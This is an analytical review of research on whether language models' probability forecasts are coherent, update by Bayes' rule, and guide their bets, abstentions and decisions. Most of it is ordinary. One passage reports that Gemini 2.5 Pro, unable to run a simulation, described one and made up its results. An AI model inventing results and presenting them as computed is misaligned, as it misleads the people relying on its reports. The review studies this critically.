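We can tell that a model's forecasts are inconsistent before we know the outcome. Suppose a model gives a dockworkers' strike a 30% chance and "no strike" a 50% chance, and treat each forecast as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The two tickets cost $0.80 together and exactly one of them will pay, so anyone who buys both is certain to make $0.20.

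A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money in every outcome. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that forecasts are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the forecasts, used as ticket prices, all come from one probability distribution, each ticket costs exactly what it pays on average. Any combination of bought and sold tickets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make money in every outcome. The harder half of the proof shows that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book.

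The argument treats a forecast as a price at which the forecaster would both buy and sell. Because a model that has only answered a question hasn't agreed to trade, the profit is hypothetical, unlike the bets in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), which the next section covers. The profit still measures how inconsistent the answers are.

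### A sure profit from stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next trading day. They expressed returns in units of the stock's own standard deviation, written z, and divided them into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "z is below −1" or "z is between −1 and 1". They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user. Across all variations, the study sent 15 models 365,100 queries about 100 stock-days (pairs of a stock and a date).

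In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| z between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| z between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| z between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The probabilities for the two narrow ranges should add up to the probability for the wide range, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for $0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, the trader collects on one of the narrow tickets and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps $0.0111.

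The general measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked,

profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

where pᵢ is the forecast for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a ticket sold), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit is also a distance. It is the smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent, judged by the forecast that has to move furthest. In the example, moving each number by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which fit.

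GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had an average profit of 0.002, so a typical set of its answers needed corrections of about 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of either average. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

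That contrast arises partly because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that knowledge gives a model little advantage. A model can make coherent forecasts without knowing anything about the stock. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics, because Joyce proved that incoherent forecasts always contain avoidable error.

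GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some models may have reasoned less than they could. Still, the result suggests that coherence won't automatically improve with general capability.

### Coffee, phone batteries and headlines

In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts often became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the guaranteed profit significantly, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note reporting a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and from one expressing optimism.

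A stray 70% could do this by pulling every answer toward 0.7. The forecast for an event might rise from 0.3 to 0.4 while the forecast for its complement stays at 0.7, making the total 1.1. A forecaster who treated the gut feeling as real evidence would have raised one forecast and lowered the other.

More useful information didn't reliably help either. Supplying a count of how many past returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. Naming the company made them somewhat less coherent.

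GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence is not mainly random variation. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging its answers improved coherence only modestly. For GPT-5.1, averaging removed most of the mismatches. Incoherence that survives averaging is stronger evidence against a settled view, because it comes from the way the model answers each question.

### Checking forecasts one rule at a time

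The earlier paper *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of questions. It took questions from prediction sites and news articles, used GPT-4o to write logically related versions, and asked models each question separately. The table shows five of its ten consistency rules. A model fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from prediction sites. The last column shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores across forecasters, first for those questions and then for questions from news articles.

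| Check | Rule | Failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 56% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20, −0.11 |

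In the conditional check, a model that gives a strike a 30% chance, and a price rise a 50% chance if the strike happens, should give a 15% chance to both happening. This check stands out because models that got such triples right tended to be accurate forecasters, and on both sets of questions it tracked accuracy better than a standard test of general knowledge did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38). Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be better at everything.

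Another reason to take the conditional check more seriously is that a forecaster can't pass it by answering 0.5 to everything, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy seven of the ten rules that way, including negation and paraphrase.

They also tried to repair inconsistent forecasts with a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they fit together better. This improved consistency on the rules the program targeted, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or the accuracy of the forecasts.

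The measure in Andrews and Sarkar's stock study covers every implication of a fixed set of events, while Paleka and colleagues test one rule at a time. But the stock study has no conditional questions, which were the most informative. The two studies' scores can't be compared directly. A forecast of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite scores 0.05 on the stock study's scale and about 0.01 on Paleka and colleagues' scale, which uses a logarithmic formula.

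Both studies could overstate incoherence, because a sensible forecaster will seem to break the rule if software writes a "negation" that isn't quite the opposite of the original question. Paleka and colleagues used a model to screen out such cases, and the stock ranges avoid the problem altogether. Cho and Koshiyama's paired questions about success and failure showed the same kind of mismatch.

### Coherent within one conversation

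Models' forecasts fit together far better when the questions are asked in the same chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested this on 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, ten for each of three rules. Under one rule, for instance, the chance that a film scores at least 95% on a review site can't exceed the chance that it scores at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, nearly every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of its scenarios. When the questions shared a chat, only 3 of the 30 scenarios allowed one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1 of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. In the stock study, asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once also removed nearly all of the incoherence.

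*From Prompts to Posteriors* takes this as a sign that models have learned the rules but lack a lasting representation, shared across chats, to apply them to. That seems right but incomplete. A model that has just written 0.3 for a strike can get 0.7 for no strike by subtraction alone, whether or not the 0.3 expressed a view.

Reversing the order of the questions would help to tell the two apart. Suppose one chat asks about the strike first and gets 0.3 for a strike and 0.7 for no strike, while another asks about "no strike" first and gets 0.5 for each. The answers in each chat add up to 1, but the forecast depends on which question came first. If both chats gave 0.3 for a strike and 0.7 for no strike, the model would more plausibly have had a view before it subtracted.

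### Changing a forecast when evidence arrives

Coherence at one moment doesn't settle how a forecast should change. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which for the strike and a union vote to authorize it says

P(strike given vote) = P(vote given strike) × P(strike) / P(vote)

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.30 chance of a strike, and unions vote to authorize a strike before 90% of strikes but also in 40% of disputes that end without one. The overall chance of such a vote is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The forecast should rise to 0.27 / 0.55 = 0.49 if the union votes to authorize a strike, and fall to 0.03 / 0.45 = 0.07 if it doesn't.

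Before the vote, the forecaster can calculate that the forecast afterward will average 0.55 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 0.07 = 0.30, the same as the current forecast. The forecast is more likely to rise than to fall, but the possible fall is larger, so the two balance. A quantity whose expected future value equals its current value is called a martingale.

A coherent forecaster should not expect new evidence of any kind to raise or lower its estimate on average. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains, an agent that expected its estimate to go up would already have raised it. The size of a change can still be predictable, since a forecaster who has seen nearly all the evidence will probably not move much. A coherent forecast can also decline steadily for a while. For example, a forecast of a strike by October will usually fall a little with each quiet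 week, and occasional sharp jumps offset those declines. Researchers therefore need many forecasts, or a controlled experiment, to find a systematic error.

### Do models react too little or too much?

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tests whether models revise their forecasts as the crowd on Metaculus does. It pairs 203 forecasting questions with news items, making 1,613 pairs. For each pair, a model forecasts first without the news and then with it, and the change in its forecast is compared with the crowd's change over the same period. Scoring against the eventual outcome would have rewarded a model that jumped to 100% on thin evidence and happened to be right.

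The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each change in a forecast counted as up, down or still, and the models matched the crowd in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match a third of the time. Every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it read the news than before. Giving the models all the news so far, instead of only the latest item, didn't reliably help, and it made the two larger reasoning models worse.

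The study concludes that models update too cautiously, but its method explains some of the result. Models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so they could not report a rise from 0.62 to 0.65. The crowd had also read much more than one news item. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model matched the crowd in nearly 49% of cases, compared with about 34% when it gave ratings. The ratings evidently understated how well the model could interpret the news.

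*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found the opposite tendency, overreaction, in reasoning models that chose experiments and revised their estimates as results came in. The models inferred more from new data than a rational agent would. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's internal estimates moved by about the right amount at first but too little later.

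I doubt these results support a general rule about language models. The tasks differ in how models receive evidence and express their estimates, and the small models in the Metaculus comparison are a poor guide to current ones. Recent models were not cautious on the Bank of Korea question, where they went from expecting a hold to doubting it once they could search.

### Drift when there is no news

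A forecaster that learns nothing new has no reason to change its forecast. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief drift, a systematic movement in a model's probabilities, by having the model answer the same question repeatedly in one text. Before each answer, they read the probabilities it gave to the available options. These could change during a single run, but their average over many runs should have stayed the same from one answer to the next.

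The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B on 50 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. These questions had known answers, so the results apply to forecasts only if the models handle uncertainty about known facts and future events in the same way. In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers in a series and then settled. Starting the series with five answers from ordinary, separate runs removed most of the shift.

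Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately. Their accuracy figures make me doubt this. On one benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when they estimated its answer from a long series that left out the first five answers. Including those five brought accuracy back to 78%. If the answers the model settles into are its true beliefs, those beliefs are much less accurate than what it says when asked normally. A more likely explanation is that the odd instruction to keep answering disrupted the model's later answers, and including the ordinary early ones restored the accuracy.

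They also trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced drift while largely preserving accuracy. They acknowledge that this training stabilizes a model's probabilities even if they are wrong, and that a lack of drift is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning.

### Knowing Bayes' rule and using it

Current models can apply Bayes' rule when a problem supplies the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes invented proteins whose properties follow stated distributions, then gives a model experimental results for an unidentified one. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it answered without reasoning and exactly the right values when it reasoned.

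A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run one, so it described a simulation and made up the results, giving a probability of 0.847 to a candidate whose correct probability was about 0.26. It gave 0.266 once it could run code. A model's fluent description of Bayesian updating is therefore poor evidence that it did any updating.

Forecasting a strike is different because nobody supplies the likelihoods. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied that situation by asking models for their own probabilities at each stage. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the study used four fixed hypotheses and compared a model's updated probabilities with those that follow from its own priors and likelihoods. Chen and colleagues call the difference the information processing gap. Models updated in a nearly Bayesian way under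 some methods of taking in evidence, but under others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb often gave better results than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. The strike example shows how such errors can make exact calculation less accurate. A model that estimates that votes occur in 40% of peaceful disputes should move from 0.30 to 0.49 when the union votes. Suppose unions actually hold votes in 70% of peaceful disputes, because the threat helps them bargain. The right forecast is then 0.27 / 0.76 = 0.36. A model that answers 0.36 while still estimating 40% violates Bayes' rule, but its forecast is better than the 0.49 it would get by following the rule.

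This makes it harder to infer a model's beliefs from a failed test. The mismatch shows that the model's stated numbers are inconsistent, but not which number is responsible. In this example, the model had apparently learned how often unions bluff and used that in its forecast, but not in its stated likelihood.

Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds this among models that have had only pre-training, using the correlation between the updates a model makes and those it should make. A high correlation doesn't show that the updates are the right size, since a model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would have a perfect correlation.

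### Does incoherence rule out belief?

On most views, believing that a strike has a 30% chance and believing that "no strike" has a 70% chance are one state described in two ways. If a model answers 30% for a strike and 50% for no strike, it is hard to say what degree of belief either number expresses, and a sceptic may conclude that there isn't one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* mentions a related argument by Simon Goldstein that models which sample their stated probabilities can't be ideally rational, because two numbers drawn separately at random will seldom add up to exactly 1.

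People aren't ideally rational either, yet we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Irrelevant numbers also sway people's estimates. In Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, people gained more from new information than most of the models did, but less than an optimal Bayesian program. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) says more generally that a decision maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent.

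I think this reply defeats the claim that any incoherence rules out belief. It is a weaker defense of a model whose answers are wildly incoherent, because people's beliefs also become hard to identify when their answers conflict badly enough. Incoherence limits how precisely we can describe a belief. GPT-OSS-120B's plain stock forecasts needed corrections of about 0.2 points, so its answers could express quite definite degrees of belief. When a model's answers need corrections of 20 points, a stated 30% might stand for anything from 10% to 50%, and we may be able to say only that the model thinks the event is fairly unlikely.

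The type of inconsistency matters too. A forecaster who misjudges the probability that three events will all happen may just have reasoned badly. Failing the paraphrase check is more worrying, because a belief about a strike shouldn't depend on how the strike is described. People sometimes fail such checks when they don't realize that two descriptions fit the same event. This explanation is less plausible for a model that reliably recognizes paraphrases when given both versions, as the results from shared chats suggest the stronger models do.

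Inconsistent answers from separate chats matter less if each instance has its own beliefs. But the instances in the stock study had the same weights and were given the same 60 returns. They differed only in which event they had to judge. They may not have had much of a view of the stock if being asked about a different event was enough to change it.

People and models may resemble each other more closely in some kinds of updating. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats an experiment in which people's revised probabilities matched those implied by their own earlier answers, and GPT-4o and Claude showed a similar match. In another of its experiments, however, nearly all of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that it treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires a probability of 100% for the other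 hypothesis, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were below 95%.

### Why coherence isn't enough

Coherent forecasts don't establish that a model believes them. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts fit together perfectly, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. The probabilities in a consistent piece of fiction, or in a well-played role such as the militant union organizer, fit together too.

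Developers can also produce coherence directly, by training a model to keep its probabilities steady or by using a program to adjust its answers. But Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent model of the world. This is plausible for questions that span subjects and are asked in separate chats, where a model can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. Passing checks on such questions would at least suggest that the answers have a common source.

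GPT-OSS-120B came close to this with the plain lists of returns, but the common source of its answers could have been very simple. A program that counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range would answer all 14 questions coherently, in any order and across any number of sessions. To show that it was doing more than counting, the model would have to revise all 14 forecasts together in response to news about the company. When Andrews and Sarkar named the company and added a real headline about it, the forecasts became much less coherent than with the returns alone.

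## Whether models act on the forecasts they state

Coherent forecasts can come from a method as simple as counting, and they don't necessarily affect what the model does next. If a model forecasts a 30% chance of a strike and then advises its client as though the strike were certain, the 30% is hard to see as a belief.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training cutoffs. They first asked each model for a probability. Then they showed it the site's own probability as a market price, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet.

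The right bet depends on the goal in the prompt. A model that only wants the highest expected winnings should put everything on the side that its forecast makes look cheap. The other goal was to maximize the logarithm of its wealth, which penalizes heavy losses. The best stake on Yes is then the fraction

(p − m) / (1 − m)

where p is the model's forecast and m is the market price. With a forecast of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, the stake is 0.100 / 0.546, or $18.30 of the $100.

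Each model bet on the side its forecast favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more than half the time. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best stake than betting nothing would have been. Poor arithmetic can't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet when the event was a fair coin toss and the market price was 0.25 or 0.75.

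A model betting at random would match its own forecast about half the time, so a worse record than that suggests a systematic cause. One possible cause is the example in the published prompt, which applies the formula to the question's own market price and an imagined forecast ten points higher, leading to a bet on Yes. A model that tended to copy the example would bet on Yes even when its forecast was well below the price. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions are consistent with one another because each model mostly chose the same side under both goals, but a fixed tendency to bet on Yes would also produce that agreement.

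The market price is another complication, because the models saw it only when they bet. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.60 and then learns that the market price is 0.40 might sensibly move to 0.45. That justifies a smaller bet on Yes but not a bet on No, since 0.45 is still above the price. A model that moved all the way to 0.40 would have no reason to bet, but the prompt required a bet, so its choice of side would be arbitrary.

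Some of the mismatches also depend on how Pal and colleagues measured the forecast. One of their two measures compared the probabilities of the tokens "T" (for true) and "F", which can give a figure far below the forecast the model states. If a model states 0.30, its token probabilities give 0.03 and the market price is 0.20, the model should bet on Yes based on its stated forecast but on No based on its token probabilities. The mismatches with stated probabilities are therefore more serious.

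In another experiment, a user told the model that its answer to a factual or reasoning question was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend an answer more often when it is more confident in it. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means higher confidence always went with holding firm more often, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Confidence influenced these models' behavior, but far from perfectly.

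The first version of the paper dates from November 2025. Pal and colleagues later added a test of whether models use a search tool when they are unsure, and retitled the paper *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. The new subtitle refers to models' "confidences" instead of their "beliefs", the word in the old title. "Confidences" suits the evidence better, because a mismatch between a model's answer and its bet doesn't show which of them, if either, expressed a belief.

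### When a choice reveals more than the forecast

A model might also bet against its forecast because of an unusual preference, such as a dislike of gambling. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, therefore assumes almost nothing about a model's preferences. It assumes only that the model tends to choose what it expects to turn out well, with some randomness, and that how well a choice turns out depends on the choice and the true state of the world. These assumptions imply two testable conditions.

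The first condition is that a model's choice should reveal nothing about the outcome beyond what its stated forecast does. Suppose a model states a 20% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If the 20% reflects all the information the model is using, the disease should be about as common in those 40 patients as in the other 60. If 35% of the first group and 10% of the second turn out to have it, the model's diagnoses contained information about who was sick that its forecasts lacked.

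The second condition is that choices should shift steadily as the forecast rises. With only two options, a model should never make a diagnosis less often when its stated probability goes up. Yamin and colleagues also let the models defer a decision, so they checked whether any way of valuing the three options would make the shift steady.

They prove that a model that meets both conditions behaves like some nearly rational decision maker who believes the stated forecasts. This is weaker than showing that the model believes them. An agent that deliberately misreports its forecasts could meet both conditions, and one that states random numbers and acts at random would meet the first.

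The experiments used records of heart disease and diabetes, along with simulated cases of children with fever or crying. Four model setups each judged 200 cases per condition five times, giving probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. All 16 combinations of model setup and condition failed the first test. To see how much the forecasts left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one, Llama's fever decisions, clearly failed.

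Yamin and colleagues say that a rational agent who fails the first test must "know more than they say". Another possible explanation is that stated probabilities are noisy. Suppose a model's answers for one patient center on 17%, but it says 15% in one session and 20% in another. A decision in a third session gives another noisy reading of the same underlying view. Combining it with a stated probability gives more information than the stated probability alone, so the model would fail the test without having withheld anything.

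### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this noise. They treat a belief as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly. If a model acts as though it has a degree of belief about a patient, that number alone should predict what the model says and does about the patient, however they phrase the question.

The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two groups had the higher average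 result. Each model answered 16 questions for every case. The table shows the kidney versions of these questions.

| Type of question | Number | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | The chance of disease, from 0 to 1 |
| Five options | 2 | A phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to do so at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
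| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| Cost of errors | 4 | Whether to screen, if a missed case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a needless screening |

Call the hidden number z. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

where P is the probability that the model says yes. Both logarithms are log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0 and certainty is infinitely far away. The slope β sets how sharply the model's choices respond to z. Together with β, the constant α sets the point at which the model switches from mostly no to mostly yes. A further assumption, that the stated probabilities scatter around z, gives z the scale of a probability.

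These restrictions matter because without them a single number could encode any behavior. Because β must be positive, a higher z must make the model more likely to act. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula's constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability answers to predict its decisions, then inferred z from its decisions to predict its probability answers.

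### A patient at 15%

If z is 0.15 for a patient, the model should recommend screening when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. Similarly, it should accept a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, because the expected result is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 points.

| Threshold | Equivalent bet | Expected result at 15% | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | +2.00 | Act |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | +0.50 | Act |
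| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | −0.25 | Don't act |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | −0.55 | Don't act |

Weighing the harm of each error leads to the same choices. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless screening, and a needless screening counts as 1, then at a probability of 15% the expected harm is 1.35 for not screening and 0.85 for screening. The 15% forecast therefore determines twelve of the decisions.

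Models aren't perfectly consistent, and the slope β measures how consistent they are. If a model's switching point exactly matches the instructions and β is 10, it will act 99% of the time at the 10% threshold and 3% of the time at the 20% threshold. If β is 1, it will act 61% and 41% of the time. At each threshold, z is the same for both values of β, but the model's choices depend on it strongly only when β is 10. Smolin and Wilder found that weak models' likelihood of acting rose slowly and noisily with z, while strong models came closer to switching at a definite point.

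The main measure of success is concordance, the share of pairs ranked correctly by the prediction, counting only pairs of cases on which the model gave different answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The less capable models did much worse, and scores generally followed a general ranking of capability.

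Smolin and Wilder then ran a harder test, predicting decisions on kinds of question, and in whole domains, that they had not used to fit the formula. For instance, they predicted Werewolf decisions with constants from the other two domains. Predictions for the strongest models remained highly accurate, while those for weaker models got significantly worse. The strong models' decisions evidently follow a common rule rather than a separate habit for each kind of question. Adding a second hidden number, which could have captured something like caution, barely improved the predictions.

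For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, since chance gives 0.50. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore usually enough to predict how it will act on a case. Weak models' stated probabilities predicted their actions much less well.

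Part of this success may come from easy comparisons. The answers to almost any sensible question about kidney disease will rank an elderly patient with diabetes above a healthy young one, so they would agree to some extent even if each answer had a separate cause. Every prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model told to screen at 10% can estimate the probability in its reasoning and compare it with 10%. This makes the threshold questions rather like a second request for a probability. The plain decision question gives no threshold or payoff, so it better tests whether a model acts on its forecast without being asked for one.

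A kidney-risk formula combined with a rule for when to screen would also fit the latent-belief model perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its behavior well, so for them the results are direct evidence of belief, at least for the stronger models.

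### The same stakes in different words

A threshold of 20%, a bet at 4 to 1, and a missed case that is four times as bad as a needless screening all imply the same choice. Weaker models treated them differently, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra switched its choice closest to the instructed thresholds.

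They suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, though not in the form of probabilities. Similarly, an experienced gardener may know which plants are more likely to survive a frost and reliably protect the right ones, yet give odds that make no sense.

Reluctance to bet could also come from a dislike of risk, as when someone gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. Caution could explain some of the overly small bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment, but not the bets on the wrong side, because a cautious bettor would bet less on the favored side without switching to the other.

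### Different reasoning, different belief

The analysis so far treats z as fixed for a given model and case, but a model can reason about the same case differently each time. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without being asked for a number. Each piece was then used to start five new conversations in which the model stated a probability, which gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

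Shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about one case. It would have explained none of the variation if answers that followed the same piece of reasoning differed as much as answers that followed different pieces, and all of it if the five answers after each piece were identical.

In a second version, the model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all 16 questions after each. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions were generally better, sometimes by a large margin, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning about the same case were still useful. Easy comparisons between patients can't explain the improvement, because the case is the same either way. The reasoning evidently shifts a model's forecasts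 and decisions together.

The experiment gives some support to both of the main candidates for who holds a belief, the model and the individual instance. Two instances of a model start with much the same outlook on a patient, presumably from training, and then diverge as they reason. A forecast from one conversation is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of what the same model will do in another.

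### Knowing when not to answer

Other studies test whether a model's stated probability guides a choice by checking whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. These probabilities are not forecasts of events, because they concern whether the model's own answer is correct, usually on a question with a known solution.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c expects c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if

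c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

To justify answering, a model needs 91% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, and 99% when it is 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, their choices to answer or abstain were consistent with their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect.

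Some of these failures are much worse than others. Judging from the published averages, when GPT-4.1 mini made the wrong choice by its own standard, its confidence was typically only about 7 percentage points from the required level. For GPT-5 nano, the gap was about 46 percentage points. A model that states 50% confidence and still answers, risking a 100-point penalty, is not acting on the confidence it stated.

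When software applied the formula to the models' stated confidence to decide when to abstain, their scores improved greatly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. The evidence from this exam is weaker than the improvement suggests, because much of the improvement must have come from answering fewer questions. GPT-5 nano's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, but abstaining from every question would have scored 0. The confidence ratings were also poor, with average calibration gaps between 47 and 85 percentage points.

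In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured the confidence of GPT-4o and three other models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors they considered, such as the question's topic. In Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the model's internal activations to resemble those from high-confidence or low-confidence answers. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. When told to abstain below a stated confidence level, the models also used their confidence to decide whether to answer.

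Differences in the instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues either stated the threshold or warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The choice of models also matters. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, the same behavior that Wang and colleagues found throughout their study.

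The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study could calculate thresholds from payoffs, so at least some models can do the arithmetic. An assistant may also be less likely to leave a question unanswered than to turn down a bet, since its training usually rewards answering. If so, its failure to abstain is better evidence of what it has learned to pursue than of what it believes. Similarly, a student who hates leaving blanks on an exam will guess even when she knows she is probably wrong.

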